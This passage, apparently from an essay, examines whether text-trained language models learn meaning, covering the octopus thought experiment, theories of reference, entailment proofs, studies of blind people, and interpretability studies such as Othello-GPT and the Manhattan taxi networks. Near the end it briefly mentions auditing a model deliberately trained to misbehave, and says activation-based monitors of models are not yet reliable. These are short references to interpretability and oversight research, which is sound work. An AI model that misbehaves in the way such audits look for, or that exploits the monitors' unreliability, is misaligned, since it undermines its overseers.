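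Different things can also play the same role. Ohm's law, V = IR, has the same form as f = ma. Only the rest of physics distinguishes voltage from force, and that includes how people measure voltage, by touching two wires to a battery. It's hard to see how a network of relations could pick out voltage if all of its parts were connected only to other words.

Piantadosi and Hill agree that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. But they regard reference as one optional part of a word's conceptual role, important for some concepts and not for others, and they think a learner can have more or less of a meaning. People's concept of water became richer when chemists discovered that it was H₂O, but it already had meaning before then.

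### Peano, water and elms

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) adapts a contrast from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In one case, ants wandering through sand leave a trail that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. The trail is an accident, like the poem on the beach, but Luke's message is a false statement about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. The paper asks whether a language model's output is more like the trail or the message.

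The only sentence Luke has ever read about Peano was wrong, and what it said is true of Gödel instead. Luke still has a false belief about Peano rather than a true one about Gödel, so whom he refers to can't depend on whom his beliefs fit. This view is called externalism about reference, and its best-known defenders are Putnam and Saul Kripke. On Kripke's account, someone first names a person or thing, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that leads back to its bearer. Luke joined the chain for Peano's name when he read that sentence.

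Putnam argued that words for natural kinds work in a similar way. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that a different chemical, XYZ, fills its rivers and falls as rain. Before modern chemistry, people on the two planets believed the same things about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those were the liquids each community had been talking about. The word's conceptual role was the same on both planets, so it can't explain the difference. Reference also depends on experts. If someone who can't tell an elm from a beech points to an elm and calls it a beech, she is wrong, because her word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

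Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. They argue that training text is more than bare form, because its words have histories that connect them to things, whether or not the model has access to those histories. If a model belongs to the community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano, the name refers to him in the model's output too. They think the right question is whether models belong to such communities, and they don't claim to have settled it.

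They also separate their conclusion from the claim that a model learns what its words refer to, which limits their reply to the octopus argument. The octopus O's word "coconut" might well refer to coconuts, since O got it from A and B, but O still couldn't recognize one or help with the bear. If externalism is right, a speaker doesn't have to learn every part of a word's meaning.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that Kripke required more than a history. Someone who picks up a name must also intend to use it for the same person as the speaker she learned it from did. Kripke's example of a break in the chain is a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention would have to be slight and implicit, because children use names successfully without thinking about speech communities. They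 leave open whether a model could have even a slight, implicit intention of this kind.

Ostertag also argues that history alone can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, since H₂O contains oxygen and both were present whenever people used the word around water. This is a gap in any account that relies only on history, but it concerns how the word first came to refer to water among people. Their interests presumably settled that long ago, since they wanted something to drink and wash in. A model would only have to inherit that reference, so the missing intention is the more serious problem.

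Other externalists propose different links between a model's words and the world. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that models don't belong to our speech communities but that their text is meaningful anyway, even when the model is an n-gram model. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, look at the history of the network's internal states instead of its words. They think these states can refer to things if training selected them for carrying information that guides successful behavior. On their account, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary for this nor enough.

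In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy reply as internalists, who explain reference by what goes on in speakers' minds. They point out that the examples are all names and natural-kind terms, and that it's much less clear what the history of "democracy" or "love" would lead back to. "Here" requires a speaker with a location, and "us" requires one with a particular group in mind. More fundamentally, they hold that people, rather than words, refer to things. On this view, the ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader's mind exactly the same data, and they affect her differently only because she suspects that Luke meant something.

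Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained entirely on ant trails that happened to spell English sentences. They think such a model would obviously have no philosophical importance, however fluent it was. But an externalist can agree, because those sentences would have no history of use, unlike the text that real models learn from.

Baggio and Murphy still want people to be able to call a chatbot's text false when it is, as with "Peano taught in Bologna" (he taught in Turin). They suggest saying that a model's text is about Peano or electrons, as the same text from a person would be, without saying that the model refers to either.

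### The company words keep

The linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that differences in meaning go with differences in distribution, the range of surroundings in which a word occurs. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in nearly all the same surroundings, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share fewer. J. R. Firth made the same point in 1957 when he wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Linguists call this idea the distributional hypothesis. Bender cites both men when she concedes that distribution gives clues to similarity.

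Similarity between words is a crude relation, however. "Hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts, since both describe soup, baths and weather, yet they are opposites. Sequences of sentences are more informative, because someone who has just written that her soup is hot is unlikely to write next that it's cold. If people generally avoid contradicting and repeating themselves, what they write next depends on what their last sentence meant.

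Several formal studies by the computer scientist William Merrill and others investigate how much a learner could infer from such clues. The earliest, *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, imagines a learner who can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is the kind of information unit tests contain. If an expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in plain arithmetic, the learner can always succeed by going through all possible strings in a fixed order and labeling each expression with the position of the first string that has the same value. For example, "2 + 6" and "8" get the same label.

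The method can fail when values depend on context. Suppose a programming language contains a fixed number M, which the learner doesn't know. The learner has to find out whether "n < M" is always true. It tries n = 1, n = 50 and n = 1,000, and the answer is yes each time. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. Because M might lie just beyond the largest n tried, no procedure that stops after finitely many questions can be right in every case.

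This proof of impossibility is valid but narrow, because it requires the learner to be right in unlimited contexts with no errors. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. A person who could ask only the same questions would fail too, so the result is at least as much about learning from finitely many examples as about learning from text.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that entailment between sentences can be worked out from the probabilities of texts alone, given certain assumptions about the people who write them. An ideal model gets all these probabilities exactly right. One sentence entails another if the first can't be true unless the second is also true. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", but not the other way around.

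In the simplest version, people choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose that a third of them have no cat, a third have one and a third have two, and that the only sentences are "I have no cat", "I have a cat" and "I have two cats". People with two cats can truthfully say either of the last two, so they say each half the time. The probability that a text begins "I have two cats. I have two cats." is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/12. The probability of "I have two cats. I have a cat." is also 1/12. The proof shows that two such probabilities are equal exactly when the first sentence entails the second. "I have a cat" doesn't entail "I have two cats", so the probabilities differ. "I have a cat. I have a cat." has a probability of 5/12, because people with one cat can't truthfully say anything else, but "I have a cat. I have two cats." has a probability of only 1/12.

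Nobody talks like this, so a second version assumes speakers who follow Grice's principles of conversation and weigh how informative a sentence is against the effort of saying it. They hardly ever add "I have a cat" after "I have two cats", because it isn't news. Since a sentence can also be rare because it's long, the test compares this with how often they say "I have a cat" twice in a row, which is equally uninformative. For a first sentence x and a second sentence y, the score is

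score = ln [P(x, y) / P(x, end)] − ln [P(y, y) / P(y, end)]

where "end" means that the text stops there. The score is zero if x entails y and above zero if y adds something new. With invented figures, the two directions come out as follows.

| x | y | Texts that go from x to y, per million that stop after x | Texts that repeat y, per million that stop after y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have two cats. | I have a cat. | 10 | 10 | ln(10/10) = 0 |
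| I have a cat. | I have two cats. | 1,000 | 5 | ln(1,000/5) ≈ 5.3 |

The proof shows that text from such speakers contains much information about meaning. But entailment is a relation between sentences, and a learner could get every entailment score right without knowing whether the sentences were about cats or teapots. The result therefore supports conceptual role theory much more than it counters Bender and Koller's argument.

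It also assumes perfect probabilities. Merrill and colleagues calculated that a learner estimating them by counting would need about 10 billion sentences to test pairs of four-word sentences, roughly as much text as GPT-3 had, and about 10 million times more for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, and simple models did recover entailment to some extent in a made-up language with seven utterances. But the researchers doubted that neural models would do so in English, because people so rarely say the same thing twice in a row that training does little to correct a model's estimate of the probability of a repetition.

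They were too pessimistic about the models and wrong about the direction. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama-2, using sentence pairs that people had labeled. The scores distinguished entailed pairs from other pairs well above chance, though far from perfectly, and better models generally did better. But in the general collections of sentences, entailed sentences were more likely to come next, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The original direction held for pairs that depended on "and" or "or", and mostly for pairs that depended on numbers, like the one about cats.

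People repeat themselves far more than the theory allows. In books, news, reviews and other text, the researchers found that about 0.2 to 1.9 percent of sentences followed from the five before them. Speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce at most about one such sentence in 100,000. Many of these sentences were repetitions for emphasis. One reviewer, who had found a lemon in a beer, added "Not an orange- a lemon." Others were conclusions, such as a remark about being disappointed in the oysters after a list of their faults. The researchers suggest that writers give details first to make a conclusion easier to follow, but this doesn't yet explain why some kinds of sentences behave differently.

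A test that works only when reversed is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The models had evidently learned something connected with entailment, but part of what they learned may be a simpler pattern. Entailed sentences tend to stay on the subject and reuse words, so even a model that did not represent entailment could give them a higher probability of coming next. Current models are much better at judging whether one sentence follows from another when asked, but they have also had post-training, so this is poor evidence of what they learned from predicting text alone.

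### Yellow marigolds and "sparkle"

People blind from birth provide a different sort of evidence, because they know a lot about things they have never seen. John Locke thought a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but would never understand what that meant, and might even take yellow for a texture. The National Eye Institute (2021) describes a Johns Hopkins University study that found otherwise. People born blind, like sighted people, judged that two bananas were likely to be the same color, and could explain why. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, adds that they made similar inferences about new objects from the category alone. So they knew more than the colors of particular things.

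Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl called Kelli, who learned "look" and "see" at about the same age as sighted children. *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2019) compared 25 adults born blind with 22 sighted adults. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, the two groups gave virtually indistinguishable judgments of which visual words are similar, including "sparkle" and "glimpse". In an earlier experiment by Gloria Marmor, blind and sighted people had extremely similar ideas about which colors resemble each other. The blind participants told Marmor that they had learned this from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress, according to The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*. Marina Bedny hypothesizes that the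 knowledge comes from casual conversation and reading, as Medical Xpress reported in *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way* (2021).

Language seems to carry much of what sight provides, but not all of it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colors of fruits and vegetables but didn't use color to sort them into groups. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early life also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

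Critics answer that blind people have bodies, four other senses and people to talk to. The clearest example is Kelli, who raised her hands when told to look up, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads. She had learned a verb of sight by connecting it with touch. Someone who has peeled a banana and knows that fruit ripens also has plenty to connect "yellow" with. Like Harnad's example of learning "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes", the studies therefore show how much language can add for a person who already has some contact with the world. They don't show that it could do this for a learner with none.

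In a thought experiment by Mandelkern and Linzen, Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a screen that displays text and sends messages he composes with his brainwaves. He gradually becomes fluent and one day writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably say that he has joined our speech community and can refer to things outside. But the story assumes that he could learn a language this way, which is what critics doubt. He also exchanges messages with people from the start, whereas a model in its first round of training only predicts text that others wrote.

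In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) objects to an analogy in a 2021 blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, who likened language models to Deafblind people and cited the writings of Helen Keller. She argues that he can't show that models are like people, with inner lives and relationships, so the analogy dehumanizes blind and Deafblind people by likening them, because of their disability, to something that isn't human. She found his argument again in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026.

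This is a good reason not to say that a chatbot is like a blind person. Even without that comparison, the experiments on blind people are evidence about how much information language carries, but they can't show whether a model can use that information.

### Facts and the word "meaning"

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on all the facts about language models. An externalist and an internalist could know exactly what was in a model's training data, how it computes each token and everything it will ever output, and still disagree about whether its "Peano" refers to Peano, because they disagree about what reference is. Piantadosi and Hill's dispute with Bender and Koller is partly of this kind. Both sides accept that a text-only model lacks something and that it may have learned useful relations among words, but they differ on whether those relations are part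 of meaning or a reflection of it.

Someone who thinks that a model has learned what "Open the window!" conventionally means doesn't contradict someone who thinks that the model never means anything by it. The first claim is about standing meaning and the second is about communicative intent, a distinction that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces to Grice's tradition. Vague wording can also create apparent disagreement in surveys. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Two respondents could have expected exactly the same behavior from such a model but answered differently because they drew the line at "non-trivial" in different places.

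Other disagreements are about facts. If text carries most conceptual roles, a text-only system should do well on the sensitive tests that Bender and Koller predicted it would fail. Researchers can test whether a model's probabilities reflect entailment or only shared words by comparing sentence pairs that have the same number of words in common. They can also measure how much contact with the world a model needs before it can connect the rest of its vocabulary to things. Whether a model has the slight intention that Kripke's account may require is only partly a factual question, because it depends on both what the model represents and what we are willing to call an intention. *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes the view of the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who thinks the question of meaning is ultimately empirical. She argues that researchers should study whether models' internal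 representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide, rather than rely on thought experiments alone.

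## What has been found inside the models

Pavlick's proposal requires a way to find out what a language model represents, and researchers have developed several. Their results bear directly on the claim by Bender and colleagues, in the stochastic parrots paper, that a model's text isn't grounded in any model of the world. Bender and colleagues inferred this from what the training data lack, but looking inside a trained network is a more direct way to check.

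For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. Nobody decides what these numbers stand for. Training adjusts the parameters that produce them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The activations may come to carry information about grammar, the writer's mood or the location of Dallas if that information improves the predictions.

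### Probes and edits

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a fact from a model's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model trained on diaries represents the weather. They run the model on thousands of entries from days whose weather they know, and record the activations. They train the probe on most of these records to tell wet days from dry ones, then test it on the rest. The simplest type, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and classifies the day as wet if the total is above a threshold.

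An accurate probe doesn't prove that the model represents the weather, because a powerful probe could compute the weather itself from traces of the input. Activations usually preserve such traces, even in an untrained network with random parameters. Researchers therefore often prefer simple probes, and they check how well the same type of probe does on an untrained network.

The model may also not use information that researchers can read from its activations. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations partway through the computation and watch the output. Suppose they leave the diary's words alone but shift the activations from "wet" toward "dry". If the model then makes "sandals" more likely and "umbrella" less likely, and random changes of the same size have no such effect, the model's predictions depend on that information.

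### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this type uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are occupied at the start. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. One move can flip discs in several directions, so it takes some effort to work out the current board from a list of moves.

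In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type network solely on lists of Othello moves to find out whether networks only memorize "surface statistics". They cited both Bender and Koller's paper and the stochastic parrots paper as arguments that next-token training is limited. Each token named one of the 60 squares where players can place a disc. The network received no rules and no picture of the board, so A4 was simply word number 4 in a vocabulary of 60. The researchers trained one version on part of a collection of about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

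Before training, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 93 percent of the time. After training, the rate was 5.17 percent for the version trained on championship games and 0.01 percent for the version trained on random games. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another version without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was only 0.02 percent.

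They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes misclassified at whichever layer gave the fewest errors.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The nonlinear probe could combine activations in more complicated ways, but this hardly helped with the untrained network, so the probe wasn't simply computing the board from the moves.

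To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues took an unfinished game and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported a different color on one square. They repeated the edit in the later layers, which would otherwise have drawn on unedited information. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed as an error. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. They also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have learned its responses to them from examples. The averages for those boards were 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

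Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The network predicts moves for both players, and a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to report "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty, accuracy rose from about 75 percent to 99.6 percent. The same probes managed at most 37 percent on an untrained network. Editing also became much simpler, because a single addition was enough:

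x′ = x + αv

Here x is the list of activations, v is the direction that represents "mine", "yours" or "empty" on a given square, and α sets the strength of the edit. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing one left 0.02.

The board doesn't explain everything the network does. In positions from about the middle of a game onward, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most of the empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut that doesn't need the whole position. But editing the board still changed the network's predictions at that stage, which suggests it uses both the board and the shortcut.

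Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the layout of the board with up to 99 percent accuracy, using a method that needs no labeled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

These experiments refute the idea that next-token training can produce only a record of which tokens usually follow which. Julian Michael's point about hidden variables holds for a real network, which recovered the state of the board even though its data never included it. But Othello is an easy case because the moves determine the board completely, whereas a newspaper report leaves out most of what happened. The network also could not have learned that the game involves discs. The same lists of moves could describe a building with 64 windows, where people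 follow the same rules to switch lights between two colors, and the same activations would track the windows equally well.

### Colors, cities and programs

Researchers have also found that models trained on ordinary text capture some of how people perceive color. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared how text-only models such as BERT represent color words with a color space in which the distance between two colors reflects how different they look to people. The two arrangements matched to a significant extent, more closely for warm colors than for cool ones. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023) repeated the comparison with a much larger set of color descriptions. The match held for plain color words but weakened considerably for subjective or abstract descriptions, so models seem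 to learn from text how the basic colors relate to each other better than they learn what somebody means by a "sad" green.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes on Llama-2 models and recovered the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. They also recovered approximate dates for historical figures, artworks and news headlines. Researchers had found geographic information in text before there were large language models. In 2012 Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh showed that the wording of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth, because places near each other tend to be mentioned together. Since Middle-earth is fictional, a map in a model's activations can't by itself show a connection with a real place. It does show that the model has learned a structure that is spread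 across the text and that few individual sentences state.

Charles Jin and Martin Rinard's *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) comes closest to Bender and Koller's example about Java. Jin and Rinard trained a model on programs that steer a robot around a grid. Before each program, the training text gave a few examples of the grid at the start and end of a run, but never the states in between. As training went on, a probe could read these intermediate states from the model's activations more and more accurately.

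Jin and Rinard also checked whether the probe was interpreting the programs itself. They changed what the commands meant, as if "turn left" now meant "turn right", and trained new probes to find the states that the programs would produce under the changed rules. A probe that could interpret programs by itself should do this equally well. The new probes did worse, so the original ones must have relied on something the model had learned about what the commands really do. Bender and Koller could reply that the before-and-after grids are a form of partial grounding, as they said of unit tests. They are, but the grids were part of the text and the model was trained only to predict tokens.

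### Rhymes, translations and text from activations

Othello-GPT is tiny compared with a commercial chatbot. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models at the time. They built a more readable approximation of the network from about 30 million "features", many of which tend to be active for a recognizable concept. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing an output, and tested the results by editing the original model.

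In one experiment, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model output "Austin", and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, although Texas appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

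In another experiment, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The chosen ending affected the words that led up to it.

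The rhyme experiment shows that a system that outputs one token at a time can work out a token before reaching it. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several other models and finds that they do something similar, with circuits that parallel those in Haiku. It is reasonable to call this planning if the term means having a state that represents a later word and shapes earlier ones. It isn't yet evidence of communicative intent, because the plan concerns the line and not a reader.

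Anthropic's plain-language account of the research reports that Claude has both a core shared by all its languages and parts specific to individual languages. When researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, largely the same features represented smallness and oppositeness, while other features depended on the language. The shared part was larger in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model.

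This matters for the argument about form because "small", "petit" and "小" have no marks or sounds in common. If the same features handle all three, they can't be tied to any one word's form. A critic can answer that the words have similar relations to other words in their languages, and that the training data contain translations. That is probably how the model learned to connect them. But then the form it has learned is something abstract that different languages share, whereas Bender and Koller defined form as the perceptible side of language.

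The researchers acknowledged that their method worked well on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only part of what the model does. The examples therefore show that such mechanisms exist, but they don't show how common they are.

Since then, researchers have tried to translate activations more directly into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents one method, an autoencoder that compresses activations into a passage of readable text and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that text. In a test described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, AI agents investigated a model that its developers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents that could use these translations did better than agents with other tools.

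A second technique, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a model's intermediate activations make it more likely to produce later. Writing in *Circuits Updates* in October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version that discards some of the noisiest data. They say it better reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as Texas in the question about Dallas, though they liken their report to preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

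An autoencoder translates activations into fluent sentences, which readers may find convincing even where they are wrong, and its developers say the explanations aren't perfect. Older methods don't carry this risk. A probe for Othello, for example, can only label a square "mine", "yours" or "empty", and researchers can check each label against the board. Anthropic also says in its announcement that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". The experiments support the claim that activations encode information and affect the output, but they don't settle whether this amounts to thought, which is part of what critics dispute.

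In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reported that Anthropic's researchers had moved away from their long-term aim of explaining neural networks completely. Fully explaining the mechanisms had proved difficult, while turning activations into text was working well enough for Anthropic to use it in monitoring its models. Lindsey adds that these monitors aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defense. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). So nobody can yet say what most of a large model's activity represents, and both sides are arguing from a small number of well-studied cases.

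### The taxi and the map

A model can also do well at predicting tokens without having learned much about the world they describe. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. Any column that isn't full is a legal move, so a program that picks columns at random and ignores the board would make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

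They then tested a more realistic case by training networks on routes through Manhattan based on taxi trips. Each route had a starting point, a destination and a series of directions, such as north or southwest. One network was trained on shortest paths, another on shortest paths over streets whose lengths the researchers had randomly altered, and a third on random walks. Nearly all of the turns each network produced were legal, and linear probes found the taxi's current position in over 90 percent of cases. The first network produced the shortest possible route between new pairs of points 97 percent of the time.

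Vafa and colleagues then looked at longer stretches. If two routes lead to the same corner and the taxi has the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. The researchers took continuations that a network gave a high probability after one route and checked whether it also gave them a high probability after the other. A network with a perfect map would score 1 on this "compression" test. The random-walk network scored 0.50 and the others scored much lower.

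The researchers also tried to draw a map from the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so the network's mistakes weren't just random errors.

The networks performed very differently when given detours. The last column of the table shows the proportion of intersections that researchers could identify from the activations at least 90 percent of the time. Those figures come from a later study by Pierre Beckmann and others.

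| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours | Intersections identifiable from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Shortest paths, altered lengths | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues concluded that all of these networks were very far from recovering the street map. This still looks right for the two trained on shortest paths. But in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of the random-walk network and found a highly accurate map.

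Beckmann and colleagues tested the network's representation of the taxi's location by changing it. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they edited the activations to place it at a different corner, from which the destination lay in another direction. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the network produced the right move for the new corner. It never produced that move without the edit, and it did so in only 8 percent of cases when the edit was toward a random intersection. They could also recover most of the streets. When they activated the representation of an intersection and gave the network a legal move, the representation of the intersection it leads to became the most active for 77 percent of streets. They also found an internal compass that represents the direction of the destination. When they disabled it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant places.

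The network failed mainly because it lost track of the taxi's position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a space of only 1,600 dimensions, so the directions overlap. The signal for the true position weakens late in a long ride when the destination is still far away, a situation that almost never occurs in the training data. The signal for a wrong intersection can then become the stronger one, and the network makes a turn that would be legal there. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct signal, success on their version of the hardest detour test rose from 63 to 72 percent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

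That is a substantial improvement but well short of perfect, so a weak position signal probably isn't the whole explanation. Still, it means the strange drawing may not be evidence of a bad map. A tourist with an accurate map will also take impossible turns if she is wrong about which corner she is on, and someone who saw only her turns might conclude that her map was nonsense. Behavior alone can't show whether the map is bad or is just being used badly. Similarly, a probe alone can't show whether a network uses the information the probe detects.

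### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a second study led by Vafa, tests whether a model can apply what it has learned to a new task. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a network to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were nearly perfect, even for systems it had never encountered. Kepler's laws also predict orbits, but Newton's theory covers forces as well, and the researchers wanted to know which of the two the network resembled.

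They gave it a little further training, this time to output the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law is

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had already learned something equivalent, a few examples should have been enough. Instead its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described them, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the same program to Newton's law.

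The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the comparison model had the planets' masses and the network didn't. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun, so the orbits contain very little information about it. The missing masses can't be the whole explanation, though, because the data included the distances. A network that lacked only the masses should still have produced a force that falls with the square of the distance, but three of the five formulas don't include distance at all.

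Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests on networks trained on Othello. After further training to output the board, a network often got squares wrong in ways that didn't change which moves were legal. It seems to have learned mainly the differences between positions that affect the next move. Beckmann and colleagues found the same tendency in the taxi network, which represents intersections similarly if they have the same legal turns. This grouping helps somewhat, because if the network confuses two such intersections, its next turn will still be legal. The network still learned the individual intersections later in training.

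The orbit study is the best evidence here for the critics. It shows that a network can predict observations almost perfectly and still fail to learn the law behind them in a form it can use elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, which learn from written explanations of gravity as well as from numbers. But if a chatbot gets the force right because physicists wrote the law down, it hasn't discovered the law from the planets' movements, and the critics can say it has learned what physicists write.

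### Meaning or richer form?

Some philosophers hold that an internal structure represents part of the world if its parts correspond to parts of the world in the right arrangement and the system uses this correspondence. Beckmann and colleagues argue that the taxi network meets both conditions. If meeting them is enough to have a model of the world, the statement in the stochastic parrots paper is not true of all networks that predict tokens. The Texas experiment suggests that it is also false of at least some chatbot output.

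Bender and Koller could accept all of this and still say that the network has learned only form, though in a richer sense than anyone expected in 2020. A mirror image of Manhattan whose inhabitants say "east" for west and "west" for east would produce taxi routes with exactly the same tokens, so a network trained on them would be identical. Nothing inside the network therefore makes its map one of Manhattan rather than of its mirror image. An externalist would answer that nothing inside a paper map without names does so either, but it is still a map of Manhattan because its maker drew it from Manhattan, and the network's training routes came from there too.

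No further probe could settle that disagreement, but the experiments can count against more specific claims. Anyone who says that token predictors have no working model of the world should give up that claim if editing an internal state changes the output as a change in the world would. If such edits don't have that effect, or if a particular chatbot behaves like the orbit network and follows a different law in each set of cases, then those who say it has a working model should give up their claim. Both tests are practical for one subject at a time, such as geography or simple physics, and the results may well differ between subjects.

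Bender and Koller's main claim, that a learner with nothing but text can't connect words to things, is harder to test. The fairest experiment would give a text-only model a little contact with the world and see how many other words it could then connect to things, as in Michael's story about the octopus and the color lavender. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tried this in 2022. For example, they showed language models what "left" meant in a simple grid, then tested them on "right". Small models did badly, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, could often apply words that the examples hadn't covered. Vafa and colleagues note that larger models also generalized to grids with different layouts.

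The grids were made of text, so a critic may want to see the experiment done with a camera. Even then, Bender could say that the examples supplied the meaning, since she already accepts that a "toe hold" can take a learner a long way. But she would have to explain why one example of "left" is enough for a model trained on a lot of text but not for one trained on very little. If any useful structure counts as meaning, no experiment could count against the view that models can learn meaning from text. Defenders of that view should therefore say beforehand what a model that has learned the meaning of "left" must be able to do with "right", and accept a failure as evidence that it hasn't learned it.

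## Whether further training, images and tools give a text predictor meaning or aims

At the end of their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller tried two prompts on GPT-2. Its replies to the plea for help against the bear were as useless as the one on Bender's slides. It also couldn't complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and they argued that the sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

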